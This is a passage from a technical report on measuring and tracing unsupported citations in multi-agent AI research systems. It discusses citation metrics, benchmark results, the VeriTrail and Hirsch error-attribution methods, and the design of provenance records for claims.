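| Uncited | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 7 |

Coverage is 8/10 = 0.80, recall is 5/10 = 0.50 and precision is 7/12 = 0.58. A developer who publishes only the coverage can truthfully say that four out of five claims have a source attached, even though only half have one that supports them. Coverage minus recall is 0.30, which is the share of laundered claims, those with citations that don't support them. Readers can't calculate this share from coverage alone.

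Coverage can rise while the report gets worse. Suppose the developer tells the aggregator to cite every claim, and for each of the two uncited claims it adds a citation to a page that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. Coverage rises to 1.00, recall stays at 0.50 and precision falls to 7/14 = 0.50. The share of claims that are laundered rises from 30% to 50%.

An aggregator can also score high on precision by citing very little. If it made ten claims, attached one good citation to the safest and left the other nine uncited, its precision would be 1.00 and its recall 0.10. Deleting every unsupported claim would raise recall to 1.00, which improves the answer if those claims were false and harms it if they were true, so it helps to report the number of supported claims as well. Du and colleagues report a similar figure, the average number of supported statement-address pairs per task,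 which they call effective citations. Longer reports tend to have more of them, so *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes the testing of another research agent, recommends also reporting the length of the output.

### Four measures for an audit

Rasheed and colleagues proposed a broader set of measures in February 2026. They assume that the system keeps a graph in which sources lead to reasoning steps and reasoning steps lead to claims. The path of a claim *c*, written π(c), is everything in the graph that leads to it. The measures are

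provenance coverage = (claims for which π(c) is complete) / (all claims)

provenance soundness = (cited pairs with v(c, s) > τ) / (all cited pairs)

contradiction transparency = (contradictions that the system reports) / (contradictions among its sources)

audit effort = average of T_c over a sample of claims

v(c, s) measures how strongly source *s* entails claim *c*, from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold that depends on the field. T_c is the number of minutes an expert needs to verify claim *c* when given the path and the sources.

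Provenance soundness is citation precision with an explicit threshold, τ, and raising τ lowers the score. Provenance coverage requires a path through the reasoning steps as well as a citation, but a complete path can still start from a page that doesn't support the claim. Recall can't be calculated from these four measures, even together. In the ten-claim report, eight claims are cited and seven of the twelve citations are good, but recall could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, depending on how the good citations are spread over the claims.

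Contradiction transparency measures how many of the contradictions among the sources the answer discloses, so it can catch omissions that recall and precision miss by examining only the claims in the answer. In the wheat example, the answer leaves out the field test on sandy soil, which contradicts the trial, so it scores 0 out of 1. The score is hard to compute because the evaluator has to find every contradiction among the sources to know how many the system missed.

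Audit effort is the measure closest to what the farmer cares about, but it takes a lot of experts' time because they have to do timed checks. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a quicker substitute. This count seems a doubtful substitute, because one step that leads to a 300-page report can take longer to check than five steps that lead to short quotes.

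This is a proposal, which Rasheed and colleagues illustrate with a made-up comparison of two designs that answer the same question with three claims drawn from four sources. The design without a reasoning record scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradictions, and the design with one scores 1.0 on all three. They didn't measure a deployed system, and they give no figure for audit effort. They also give two conflicting explanations of the 0.25 soundness score. One is that one of four pairs is valid, and the other is that one of four claims has a complete path, although the example contains only three claims.

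### What tests of research systems have found

*DeepTRACE*, a 2025 audit by Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, measured real output. It split answers into statements and built two matrices, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. Comparing the two reveals bad citations and claims supported by a different source from the one cited. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the audit found citation accuracy ranging from 40% to 80%.

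The most recent results are from October 2026. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues ran two open research systems on the DeepResearch Bench tasks. GPT-5 then read the logs and recorded whether each task showed "synthesis hallucination", meaning that the report contained claims that the retrieved material did not support.

| Test | Date | Tasks | Judge | What it measured | Result |
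|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | answers from April and May 2025 | 100, written by experts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | citations that support their statement, four products | 78% to 90% |
| *DRACO* | February 2026 | 100, from Perplexity users | Gemini 3 Pro | citation part of a weighted checklist, seven systems | 42% to 65% |
| Onweller and colleagues | May 2026 | 130, from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp | not named | citations whose page supports the facts, 14 models | 24% to 77% |
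| Yu and colleagues | October 2026 | the 100 of DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5 | reports with any synthesis hallucination, two systems | 25% and 80% |

In the 2025 test, Perplexity's product had the highest citation accuracy (90%), followed by Grok (84%), Gemini (81%) and OpenAI's product (78%). Gemini had by far the highest number of effective citations, about 111 per task compared with 31 for Perplexity.

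Onweller and colleagues found the widest gap between how often citations look right and how often they support the facts. They tested models inside their own research agent, not the companies' finished products. For GPT-5.4, almost every link worked and 93.7% of the pages were on the right topic, but only 47.7% supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate, at 76.8%, and GPT-5 Mini had 38.9%. A reader who checked only that each link opened a page on the right subject would approve almost all of these citations.

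Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their tools. As the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine more pages, which fits with what happens to details in long chains of rewriting.

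The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The paper doesn't report how many citations each figure is based on, and 78.6% could be as few as 11 out of 14. GPT-5.4 also scored higher in the main test, where the leading models made 73 to 211 calls, than it did in this test at any limit above two calls. Still, both models got worse over the range of limits, so a developer who raises an agent's search limit should measure citation precision again.

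*DRACO* is less closely tied to entailment. Each task has about 39 criteria written by experts, and about five of them concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the right primary documents. A report can meet those criteria and still attach a good document to the wrong sentence. On the citation criteria, Perplexity's product scored 64.6%, Gemini's scored 51.5%, and OpenAI's with o3 scored 45.8%.

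Perplexity wrote the test and came first in it, which is a reason for caution. But it chose the tasks in a way that worked against its own product. It drew them from requests where its users had been unhappy with the answer, and it sent a task back for revision whenever its product scored above 90%.

The error analysis by Yu and colleagues counts reports rather than claims, so a report with one unsupported claim counts the same as a report with thirty. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, had synthesis hallucinations in 25 of its 100 reports, and Step-DeepResearch, running on Step-3.5-Flash, had them in 80. Yu and colleagues attribute these hallucinations to the system filling in parts of the requested structure for which it had found no evidence. GPT-5 judged both sets of reports, including the set it had written itself, so the measured gap may be larger than the true one.

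The two systems are much closer on the citation score from DeepResearch Bench, at 0.468 and 0.414. Yu and colleagues don't say which citation measure this is, but it is presumably citation accuracy. If so, more than half of the citations didn't support their claims, even in the system that rarely hallucinated by GPT-5's count. One possible reason is that one retrieved page may support a claim while the citation points to another.

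### Why the figures differ so much

The best citation scores in the table, 90% in 2025 and 77% in May 2026, measure different things, so they don't show a decline. *DREAM* (2026), another method for evaluating research agents, points out that benchmarks in this field differ in their terms, their scope and how they carry out checks. It also separates factual correctness from support by a citation, which some scores combine.

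One disagreement is over how to score reports without citations. Du and colleagues score them zero, while Onweller and colleagues count only the citations that exist and list separately how often a model produced any. Under the second method, Pixtral Large scores 51.4% for supported facts, above GPT-5.4's 47.7%, even though it produced citations on only 16.7% of the questions. It would score about 9% if its reports without citations counted as zeros and every report had equal weight.

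The score also depends on how results are averaged across reports. If one report has two citations, both good, and another has 98, of which 49 are good, the average of the two reports' scores is 75%. Du and colleagues use this method. Pooling all 100 citations gives 51%. A system that writes a few very long reports can look much better or worse depending on which method is used.

Weighting the criteria can change a score even when every verdict stays the same. *DRACO* gives important criteria more points, and on citations Perplexity's product scores 64.6% with these weights and 75.1% without them. With differences in judge, search budget, dead links and matching rule as well, two careful teams could publish figures 30 points apart for the same report.

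A published percentage is a poor guide to how far to trust a product unless the products being compared were scored on the same test on the same date. The method is more useful to a developer who keeps the rules, judge and questions the same when scoring each new version of a system. Even then, most of these tests measure precision or something near it. Recall figures are scarcer, and those that Hirsch and colleagues obtained for AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit belong in the discussion of tracing errors to a step.

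According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, no current benchmark traces a claim to its citation, then to the source passage, and then checks whether the source is reliable. A report that cites the trade magazine for the 4% gain would get full marks for that citation, even though the magazine only repeats the trial's result.

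## Finding the step at which support was lost

Suppose the developer of the farmer's research system finds that half of its claims lack support, including the claim that the gains last for years. An agent may have written that claim in a note from memory, as with note B, or by exaggerating a page that mentions a second season. Or the aggregator may have made the claim up even though all the notes were sound. The finished sentence and the recall are the same in all three cases, but the developer needs to change an upstream agent in the first two and the aggregator in the third.

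AI-Q's orchestrator runs on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on Nemotron Nano 30B, a much smaller open model. A developer who wrongly blames the researcher may pay for a bigger model there, when changing the orchestrator's prompt may have been enough. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 real runs of research agents to study which parts of a run make the answer unreliable.

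### What to store from each run

An ordinary log shows that the aggregator ran after the agent that wrote note B, but not that the aggregator received the note. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that the graphs in LangGraph, a toolkit for building such systems, have this limitation, since a link between two steps gives only their order. To find the step where support was lost, a developer needs to keep:

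- every text that a model wrote along the way, with an ID
- for each of these texts, the IDs of the texts that the model had as input
- the retrieved pages, as they were when the agent read them
- the citations, in the places where they stood in each text

Few people keep both human verdicts on the final text and all the texts in between. Metropolitansky and Larson found no public dataset that had both. They wanted to reuse an older set of book summaries but had to generate the summaries again because its makers had not kept every intermediate one.

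Hirsch and colleagues studied three systems and had to write separate code for each to recover what each agent had passed to the others. AI-Q's agents hand over some of their work as files, so the code credits each file that the orchestrator opens to the agent that last wrote it. In TrajectoryKit, the researchers could not test the snippets in the search listings because they didn't have the pages the snippets came from.

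### How VeriTrail walks back from the answer

VeriTrail, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, represents a finished run as a directed acyclic graph, G = (V, E). Each node *v* is a piece of text, such as a source passage, a note or the final answer. An edge (u, v) means that *u* was an input to the step that wrote *v*. If a model condenses five passages into one summary, the graph has six nodes for that step, with an edge from each passage to the summary.

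The set of inputs to *v* is src(v). The source passages, V_0, have no inputs, and the final answer is v\*. Each node has a stage number, lowest for the sources and highest for the answer. In the wheat example, the pages are stage 1, the notes stage 2 and the answer stage 3.

The check then works as follows.

1. A language model splits the final answer into claims, and VeriTrail checks each claim separately.
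2. VeriTrail takes the texts that the aggregator had as input, src(v\*), splits them into sentences and gives every sentence an ID.
3. A language model picks the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. It returns their IDs and a summary of what they contain. The program discards any ID that it didn't assign.
4. A language model reads this evidence and returns "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive". If the previous step found no sentences, the verdict is "Not Fully Supported".
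5. VeriTrail goes back one step towards the sources and repeats the selection and the verdict. After "Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive", it follows only the texts that yielded evidence. After "Not Fully Supported", it looks at the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
6. The walk ends when VeriTrail has checked the source passages, when no texts are left, or after *q* verdicts of "Not Fully Supported" in a row. The developer chooses *q*.

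Because the model returns IDs, the evidence trail can't contain an invented quotation, although the model can still pick the wrong sentences or miss the right ones. The verdict is a weaker point because it can depend on another rewrite. The model that gives the verdict reads the full text of source passages, but for notes it reads only the summary from step 3. Metropolitansky and Larson chose this because a single sentence such as "He served as its CEO" is unclear out of context.

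To name the step at fault, VeriTrail finds the last round, *n*, in which the claim was still "Fully Supported" before the final verdict of "Not Fully Supported". If V_e(n) is the set of texts that yielded evidence in that round, then

error stages = { stage(v) : v ∈ V_e(n), v ∉ V_0 }

VeriTrail traces the error to the texts that contained the claim but whose own inputs didn't support it. If the first *q* verdicts were all "Not Fully Supported", it traces the error to the final answer. If the claim was never fully supported and some verdicts were inconclusive, it doesn't identify a stage.

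In the wheat example, suppose the agent that wrote note B had opened two pages, neither of which mentions later seasons. In the first round, VeriTrail checks the claim of lasting gains against the notes, finds it in note B and returns "Fully Supported". In the second, it checks the two pages, finds no support and returns "Not Fully Supported". The error stage is 2, the notes. VeriTrail also checks the claim that several studies show the gain. It returns "Not Fully Supported" in the first round, because the notes describe only one such trial, and again in the second, when it checks the pages. With *q* set to 2, the walk ends there and the error stage is 3, the aggregator's answer.

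If the agent had written note B without opening any page, the note would have no inputs. A graph that treats every text without inputs as a source would then count the note as a source and the claim as fully supported. VeriTrail assumes that every text ultimately comes from a given set of documents, so a developer who applies it to agents that can also write from memory has to mark the retrieved pages as sources.

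Microsoft's post on VeriTrail has two real examples from an archive of news articles. In one, the final answer stated that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The closest sentence among its inputs claimed only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales, without mentioning China. A text from one step earlier linked battery problems to China's electric-car market, but not to sales. VeriTrail traced the error to the final answer, which had dropped a hedge and joined two separate statements. Metropolitansky and Larson don't specify which of these changes decided the verdict.

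The other example is a claim about legislative efforts to lower the cost of diabetes supplies in the United States. VeriTrail rated it "Fully Supported" in four successive rounds and traced it to a quote about a bill in North Carolina to cap the price of insulin. A strict reader might consider one state's bill on one drug weak support for the claim, but the trail at least lets the reader see the quote.

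### How well it detects unsupported claims

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two datasets. FABLES+ has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books. A model wrote each summary by summarising passages of the book, then merging those summaries in groups until one remained. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG generated the answers by extracting people, things and relationships from the articles, writing a report on each cluster of related people and things, and answering the questions from the reports. Human readers judged 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims to be not fully supported.

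The table compares VeriTrail, running on GPT-4o, with three simpler methods. Macro F1 is the average of a method's F1 scores on supported and unsupported claims, so a method must do well on both to score high.

| Method | Books: macro F1 | Books: unsupported claims caught | Books: alarms that were right | News: macro F1 | News: unsupported claims caught | News: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
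| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 | 86.5% | 44.1% | 76.6 | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 | 70.8% | 75.6% | 79.5 | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Retrieve 15 passages, then judge | 69.6 | 69.8% | 39.6% | 75.1 | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro reads everything | 61.1 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 49.8 | 70.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini reads as much as fits | 60.7 | 17.7% | 68.0% | 62.9 | 29.1% | 60.7% |

VeriTrail had the best macro F1 on both datasets, but its results depend heavily on *q*. With *q* at 1, it caught nearly nine out of ten unsupported claims, but about half of the claims it flagged were supported. With *q* at 3, most of the claims it flagged were unsupported, but it missed 44% of the unsupported news claims. The low setting can work for a developer who has people to review flagged claims, but one who deletes them automatically would lose many supported claims.

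On the book claims, the better detection came mainly from careful selection of evidence, while the walk back located the error. In a smaller test, Metropolitansky and Larson kept the walk but replaced the model that selects sentences with a search for similar text. This version did worse on the book claims than the simple method, which retrieves passages and judges them directly, but it did better on the news claims. The models that read everything were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

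Metropolitansky and Larson looked through 120 wrong verdicts and found that some of the missed claims were small additions. One book summary called a character's friend her husband, and the model accepted this because she was eager to see him again. Some false alarms came from missing context. A claim about Nike's sales in North America failed because the model selected the right sentence but not the heading, several lines earlier, that named the region. The task was also hard for the five people who annotated the news claims. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, so some of VeriTrail's errors may be disagreements over the right answer.

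With GPT-4o and *q* at 3, checking a news claim cost $2.12, or about $59 for an average answer of 28 claims, close to what the human annotators cost. DeepSeek-V3 with *q* at 1 reduced the cost to $0.12 per claim. At these prices, tracing makes more sense for a sample of runs during development than for every answer.

### Where the errors arose

In the book summaries, VeriTrail traced 20% of the unsupported claims to the summaries of single passages, 47% to the merged summaries in the middle and 32% to the final summary. In the news answers, the largest share, 41%, came from the reports on clusters, and 22% came from the final answer. In both processes, most of the unsupported claims were already in the text that the last model received, and the stage that introduced the most was one that merged material from many places.

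These percentages are less certain than the confidence intervals in the paper suggest. They come from only six books and seven questions, and each version of VeriTrail correctly flagged an average of just 24 claims for the books and 32 for the news. Metropolitansky and Larson pooled 13 versions for the books and 15 for the news, so the same few dozen claims were counted many times. The distribution was largely similar across versions, but they all use the same method and could make the same mistakes. No human checked whether VeriTrail had identified the right stage.

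### Testing each agent against its own input

VeriTrail ignores citations and checks only whether the text supports a claim, whereas the method of Hirsch and colleagues relies on citations. They compare a sentence an agent wrote with everything that agent received, assuming the input is correct. The agent must write only what its cited input supports and carry the citations forward. An agent that accurately repeats someone else's mistake, with its citations, therefore passes.

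A language model, GPT-5 mini, runs the test in order and stops at the first failure.

| Error | What the test finds | Case from AI-Q's orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | the input doesn't support all of the sentence | conclusions about Japanese shoppers and food safety that no note contained |
| Uncited input reliance | the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of text that had no citation | a point about how to inspect a trading model, from an uncited note, now with a journal article attached |
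| Uncited output | cited input supports the sentence, but the sentence has no citation | Berkshire Hathaway's plan in 1992 to keep its main holdings; the note had cited the shareholder letter |
| Insufficient citations | the sentence has citations, but they leave out sources that it needs | figures on central banks' reserves, cited to a different document from the one in the note |

Here, "hallucination" means a claim that was not in anything the orchestrator received, even if the cited source supports it. Some of the conclusions about Japanese shoppers were in the article the orchestrator cited but not in its input, so they probably came from the model's training. The test still counts the sentence containing them as an error, which is sensible because the orchestrator had no way to verify them.

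The wheat example shows why uncited input reliance is the plainest form of claim laundering. Suppose the aggregator had written a separate sentence, "The gains last for years [1][2]." The judge first looks for support in the notes and finds it in note B, so the sentence isn't a hallucination. It then looks for note B's citations and finds none. Once it removes the uncited text, nothing left supports the sentence, so the verdict is uncited input reliance.

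The aggregator added almost nothing to note B apart from the citations, so a checker that only looks for added facts would pass the sentence.

The test gives each sentence only one label, so it can miss other errors in this case. The original wheat sentence also described one trial as "studies", so the judge would probably label it a hallucination and not check for the missing source. If the judge does find uncited input reliance, it doesn't check the two citations, so the label doesn't distinguish an aggregator that repeats note B without a citation from one that adds false citations.

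### What the test found in three systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They first sampled about 200 sentences from most of the agents and tested each sentence against the input of the agent that wrote it. Then they traced back the sentences in the final reports that failed on citation recall. If a sentence failed the same test against the orchestrator's input, they attributed the failure to the orchestrator and stopped. If it passed, they repeated the test on the agent that had written the supporting text.

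Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

| System | Agent | Model | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | summary from the search service | not known | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
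| MS-Agent | reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | none |
| TrajectoryKit | orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | none |

The two columns of percentages differ greatly for AI-Q. Its researcher makes a mistake in seven out of ten sentences, but accounts for only about one in seven of the errors that reach the reader. A developer who only tested each agent separately would replace the researcher, while one who only traced the final errors would work on the orchestrator.

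The systems also differ in the type of error they make. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the final errors in AI-Q, about 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit. Most of AI-Q's other errors were citation errors by the orchestrator. TrajectoryKit's hallucinations were often precise but invented statistics attached to sources that didn't contain them. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for general quality, so a developer who relied on quality scores wouldn't have noticed the hallucinations.

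To check the method, annotators labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports using the same categories. The judge and the annotators chose the same label in 76% of cases and agreed on which input sentences gave the support in 75%. With 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement on labels could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 86%. All the sentences came from final reports, so nobody has checked the verdicts on the researcher's notes, or any verdicts on the other two systems, in this way. Tracing an error through two agents also depends on two verdicts. If each were right 76% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right 58% of the time.

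### Do stronger models make different errors?

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator runs on the strongest model and hallucinates least. Hallucinations made up 31% of the mistakes by AI-Q's orchestrator and 79% of those by its researcher. MS-Agent's orchestrator had no hallucinations in the sample, while they made up 92% of its researcher's mistakes. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and hallucinations dominate at every step. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that a model's strength probably matters more than its position in the chain.

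This is plausible, but the evidence is observational, as they acknowledge. The orchestrators differ from the researchers in model, task, prompts and the kind of text they receive. A researcher has to work out what several web pages establish, while an orchestrator can often reuse a sentence from a note. Nobody ran AI-Q with GPT-5.2 as the researcher, which would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role.

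Summaries of single web pages allow the closest thing to a direct comparison between the two systems. In MS-Agent, where GPT-5 nano writes these summaries, 0.9% of the sampled sentences had a mistake, compared with 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. But MS-Agent's summariser has an easier task, because MS-Agent passes on short pages word for word and cuts long pages at 50,000 characters, while TrajectoryKit allows 200,000.

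Some evidence also suggests that stronger models don't always make fewer errors. Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-3.5 Turbo write half of their book summaries and GPT-4 the other half. Annotators found 12% of the claims from GPT-3.5 unsupported and 14% of those from GPT-4. The models summarised different books, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse, and both models are long out of date. But the result suggests that using a better model won't necessarily fix unsupported claims in a chain of summaries.

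The task seems to matter at least as much. In the summaries from AI-Q's search service, which each cover several pages, 62.0% of the sampled sentences had a mistake, a far higher rate than in either system's summaries of single pages. Only 3.8% of the verbatim snippets from the same service failed, but they were checked only for the loss of necessary context, which is an easier test.

### Who gets the blame for an error made twice

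The search for the agent at fault starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first local error, which affects the 84.7% figure. Suppose a researcher agent invents a figure and attaches a citation to it, and the orchestrator repeats the figure without the citation. The orchestrator's sentence fails as uncited output, so the search ends before it reaches the researcher's error. If the developer fixes the orchestrator to keep the citation, the sentence will still fail on recall, because the cited page doesn't support the figure.

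An orchestrator's hallucination can't hide an earlier error in a note, because no note supports the sentence. But about 70% of the errors attributed to AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, and any of these could hide one. Uncited input reliance always involves an earlier error, because an agent submitted a claim without a source, but the method always attributes the failure to the agent that used the claim.

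Hidden errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. If the orchestrator's errors were independent of the researcher's, and every error in a note reached the report, then with the error rates in the table

share of final sentences with an error = 1 − (1 − 0.309)(1 − 0.708) ≈ 0.80

Even though the method stops at the first error, it would attribute about 39% of these errors (0.309 / 0.80) to the orchestrator. The actual error rate in the final report is about 41%, and the orchestrator's share is 84.7%. So most of the researcher's mistakes must disappear before the final report. The orchestrator may leave out the weak sentences, or the full web page may support a sentence that the researcher's excerpts didn't.

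The orchestrator can also make an invention harder to spot without making an error of its own. In one AI-Q run, a researcher invented a set of commands for scheduling servers on Google's cloud and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague sentence about scheduled limits "via managed capabilities" and kept the citation. The orchestrator passed the local test, so the search continued and correctly traced the error to the researcher. But the rewrite removed the commands, which a reader could have tried and seen fail.

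Other papers assign blame differently. *AgentHallu* (2026) looks for the step whose correction would make a wrong final answer right, and when several steps are wrong, it treats the earliest as the main cause. By that rule, the researcher is responsible for the invented figure. VeriTrail would also trace the claim of lasting gains in the wheat example to note B, whereas Hirsch and colleagues would blame the aggregator.

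This helps to explain why VeriTrail put 22% to 32% of the errors at the last step and Hirsch and colleagues put 53% to 100% there. Part of the gap is due to definitions, though the systems and tasks also differ. A developer can use the later step to stop bad claims from reaching readers, because a fix there catches errors from every agent upstream, but needs the earlier step to reduce how many bad claims are produced. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested six research agents on 100 tasks that are especially likely to cause hallucinations. It names the spread of earlier hallucinations as one of the main causes of failure, which is a reason to check earlier steps too.

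Even with an agreed rule, locating errors automatically is hard. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) studied failures in multi-agent systems more generally. In one of its settings, automatic methods picked the right agent in 52% to 69% of cases and the right step in only 23% to 38%. Those failures were wrong results on tasks, which may be harder to trace than a single claim. Still, a developer should treat the agent that an automatic method picks as a lead to check by hand.

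### Two repairs

A better way to test a diagnosis is to fix the suspected step and see whether the errors go away. Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two changes to AI-Q on all 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench. One added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The other removed the researchers' notes from the orchestrator's input, leaving only verbatim snippets from the pages the notes cited.

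| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Quality of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The numbers after ± are standard errors. The gains in recall, which Hirsch and colleagues call substantial, are only about five points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be five to six points, so a gain of this size could easily be chance. All versions answered the same 50 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer result, but the paper doesn't report one. The original system's recall was 58.7% on the first 20 tasks and 64.5% on all 50, so the choice of tasks changed the score more than either repair did. The evidence is somewhat better for precision with snippets,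 where the gain of 6.5 points is nearly twice its standard error.

Both repairs are easy to try, and neither lowered the quality score noticeably, so they are worth testing anyway. The snippets also give the diagnosis some support, since AI-Q seems to do no worse without its least reliable agent's notes.

The effect of the added instruction is more mixed than the recall suggests. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, so the model began to attach more citations. But citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%, which means the other two kinds, uncited input reliance and insufficient citations, grew from about 22% of its errors to about 47%. The total number of errors fell, but probably not by enough to explain this larger share.

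Some sentences that used to have no citation may now have one that doesn't support them, which is worse for readers because they can at least see when a citation is missing. The rise in citation precision is evidence against this, but it is small enough to be chance. The researcher's share of the final errors also rose after the change, from 14.8% to 23.0%. It could have risen because repairs to the orchestrator exposed errors in the underlying notes, but it would also rise if the researcher's errors stayed the same and the orchestrator made fewer.

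## Designing the record that travels with each claim

Even a careful aggregator can't determine from the wording of note B that it has no source. That fact needs to be stored outside the sentence, where rewording can't erase it. A developer can do this by giving each claim a structured record as soon as an agent writes it down.

A record with eight fields is enough for the wheat example. The table shows these fields filled in for the three notes. The passages from the trial and the magazine are invented. Note D, from the field test on sandy soil, would have its own record and appears here only as a conflict.

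| Field | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | A | B | C |
| Claim text | one trial of 40 plots suggests the additive may raise wheat yield by about 4% | gains last several seasons | a trade magazine reports a 4% gain |
| Support status | quoted, contested | no source | quoted, contested |
| Source | trial [1], with a saved copy | none | magazine [2], which relies on trial [1] |
| Exact passage | "The 40 plots suggest a gain of 4.1%." | none | "A trial found that yields rise by 4%." |
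| Produced by | agent 1, reading step | agent 2, writing step | agent 3, reading step |
| Changes made | 4.1% became "about 4%"; "may" added | nothing to compare with | reworded |
| Conflicting claims | D | none known | D |

The ID has to stay the same when the wording changes. *GraphRAGProv* (2026), which describes a way to turn documents into a database of facts, gives every occurrence of a fact its own ID, even when two passages state the same fact. Under this rule, A and C remain separate records, and a program can trace both to trial [1].

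The exact passage is the easiest field to check because a program only has to search the saved page for the words. When GraphRAGProv can't find a quotation on the page, it sends the quotation back to the model for correction and accepts it as exact evidence only after finding it there.

The passage also has to come from outside the system. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a tool that writes fault reports from support tickets. The tool also stores exact quoted text with each claim, but takes it from the output of the agent that made the claim. This shows which agent is responsible. But in the wheat case, the quotation behind the lasting gains would be note B's own sentence, which would match perfectly. ASTRA tags items that meet its confidence threshold as "VERIFIED" before a model writes the report, so such a record could make note B look more reliable than it would with no record.

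Agents shouldn't grade their own claims. *FactReview* (2026) presents a tool for reviewing scientific papers. A model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and which side it favours, and a program then sets the claim's status by fixed rules. Much of the wheat table could work this way. If the source field is empty, the program writes "no source", and if the conflicts field has an entry, it adds "contested". Only choosing between "quoted" and "inferred" requires a judgment about meaning.

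*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which studies how well models back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes, makes a distinction that is useful for recording changes to a claim. Its judge decides whether a faulty claim overstates a point in the quote or adds one the quote doesn't mention. Writing "show" where the trial has "suggest" is an overstatement, which a developer can fix by restoring the verb. Citing the trial for lasting gains that the quote doesn't mention adds a point, which changing the verb can't fix.

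A ninth field could record what the claim doesn't establish. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes this field under the name "limitation". For note A, it might read "one trial, nothing on later seasons".

An agent can read the sandy-soil test, ignore it, and still submit a tidy record with an empty conflicts field. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues: if only the audited party writes the record, the record can't establish that nothing is missing, and protecting a log from tampering doesn't make it complete. The program that fetches pages should therefore keep its own list of what the agents opened. Comparing that list with the records would show that an agent opened the sandy-soil page but no claim cited it.

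### Why a database can compute what agents have to record

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a piece of data in a database query's result. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced its presence in the result, and where-provenance is the places it came from.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain both with an online travel portal. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. BayTours is in the result, and it has one row in the agency table (t1) and two boat tours in the other (t5 and t6). A set of input rows *W* is a witness for an output row *r* if those rows alone are enough for the query *Q* to return it:

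r ∈ Q(W)

The why-provenance of the BayTours row is {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}, because the agency row plus either tour row is enough to produce it. The where-provenance of the phone number is the phone cell of t1. A later notion, how-provenance, also records how the query combined the rows, including whether it used a row twice.

The query is a short text with fixed rules, so a program can work out the lineage afterwards from the query, the source tables and the result, without anything being recorded while the query runs. Cheney and colleagues call this the lazy approach. In the eager approach, the database carries labels along as it computes. This takes extra time and space, but it still works if the source data later disappears. According to the documentation of ProvSQL, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, tracking the source of every cell slows down every query, so the feature is off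 by default.

Even in a database, you can't tell where a value came from by looking only at the result, because its source depends on how someone wrote the query. Both tables in the example contain the agency's name, so two queries that always return the same rows can copy the name from different tables.

An aggregator is also a function from notes to text, but it has no fixed rules from which a program could work out the lineage of a sentence. A developer could delete a note, run the model again and see whether the sentence disappears, but the wording varies from run to run. A model may also write that the gains last for years with no notes at all, because it learnt something similar in training, which would make the empty set a witness for the sentence.

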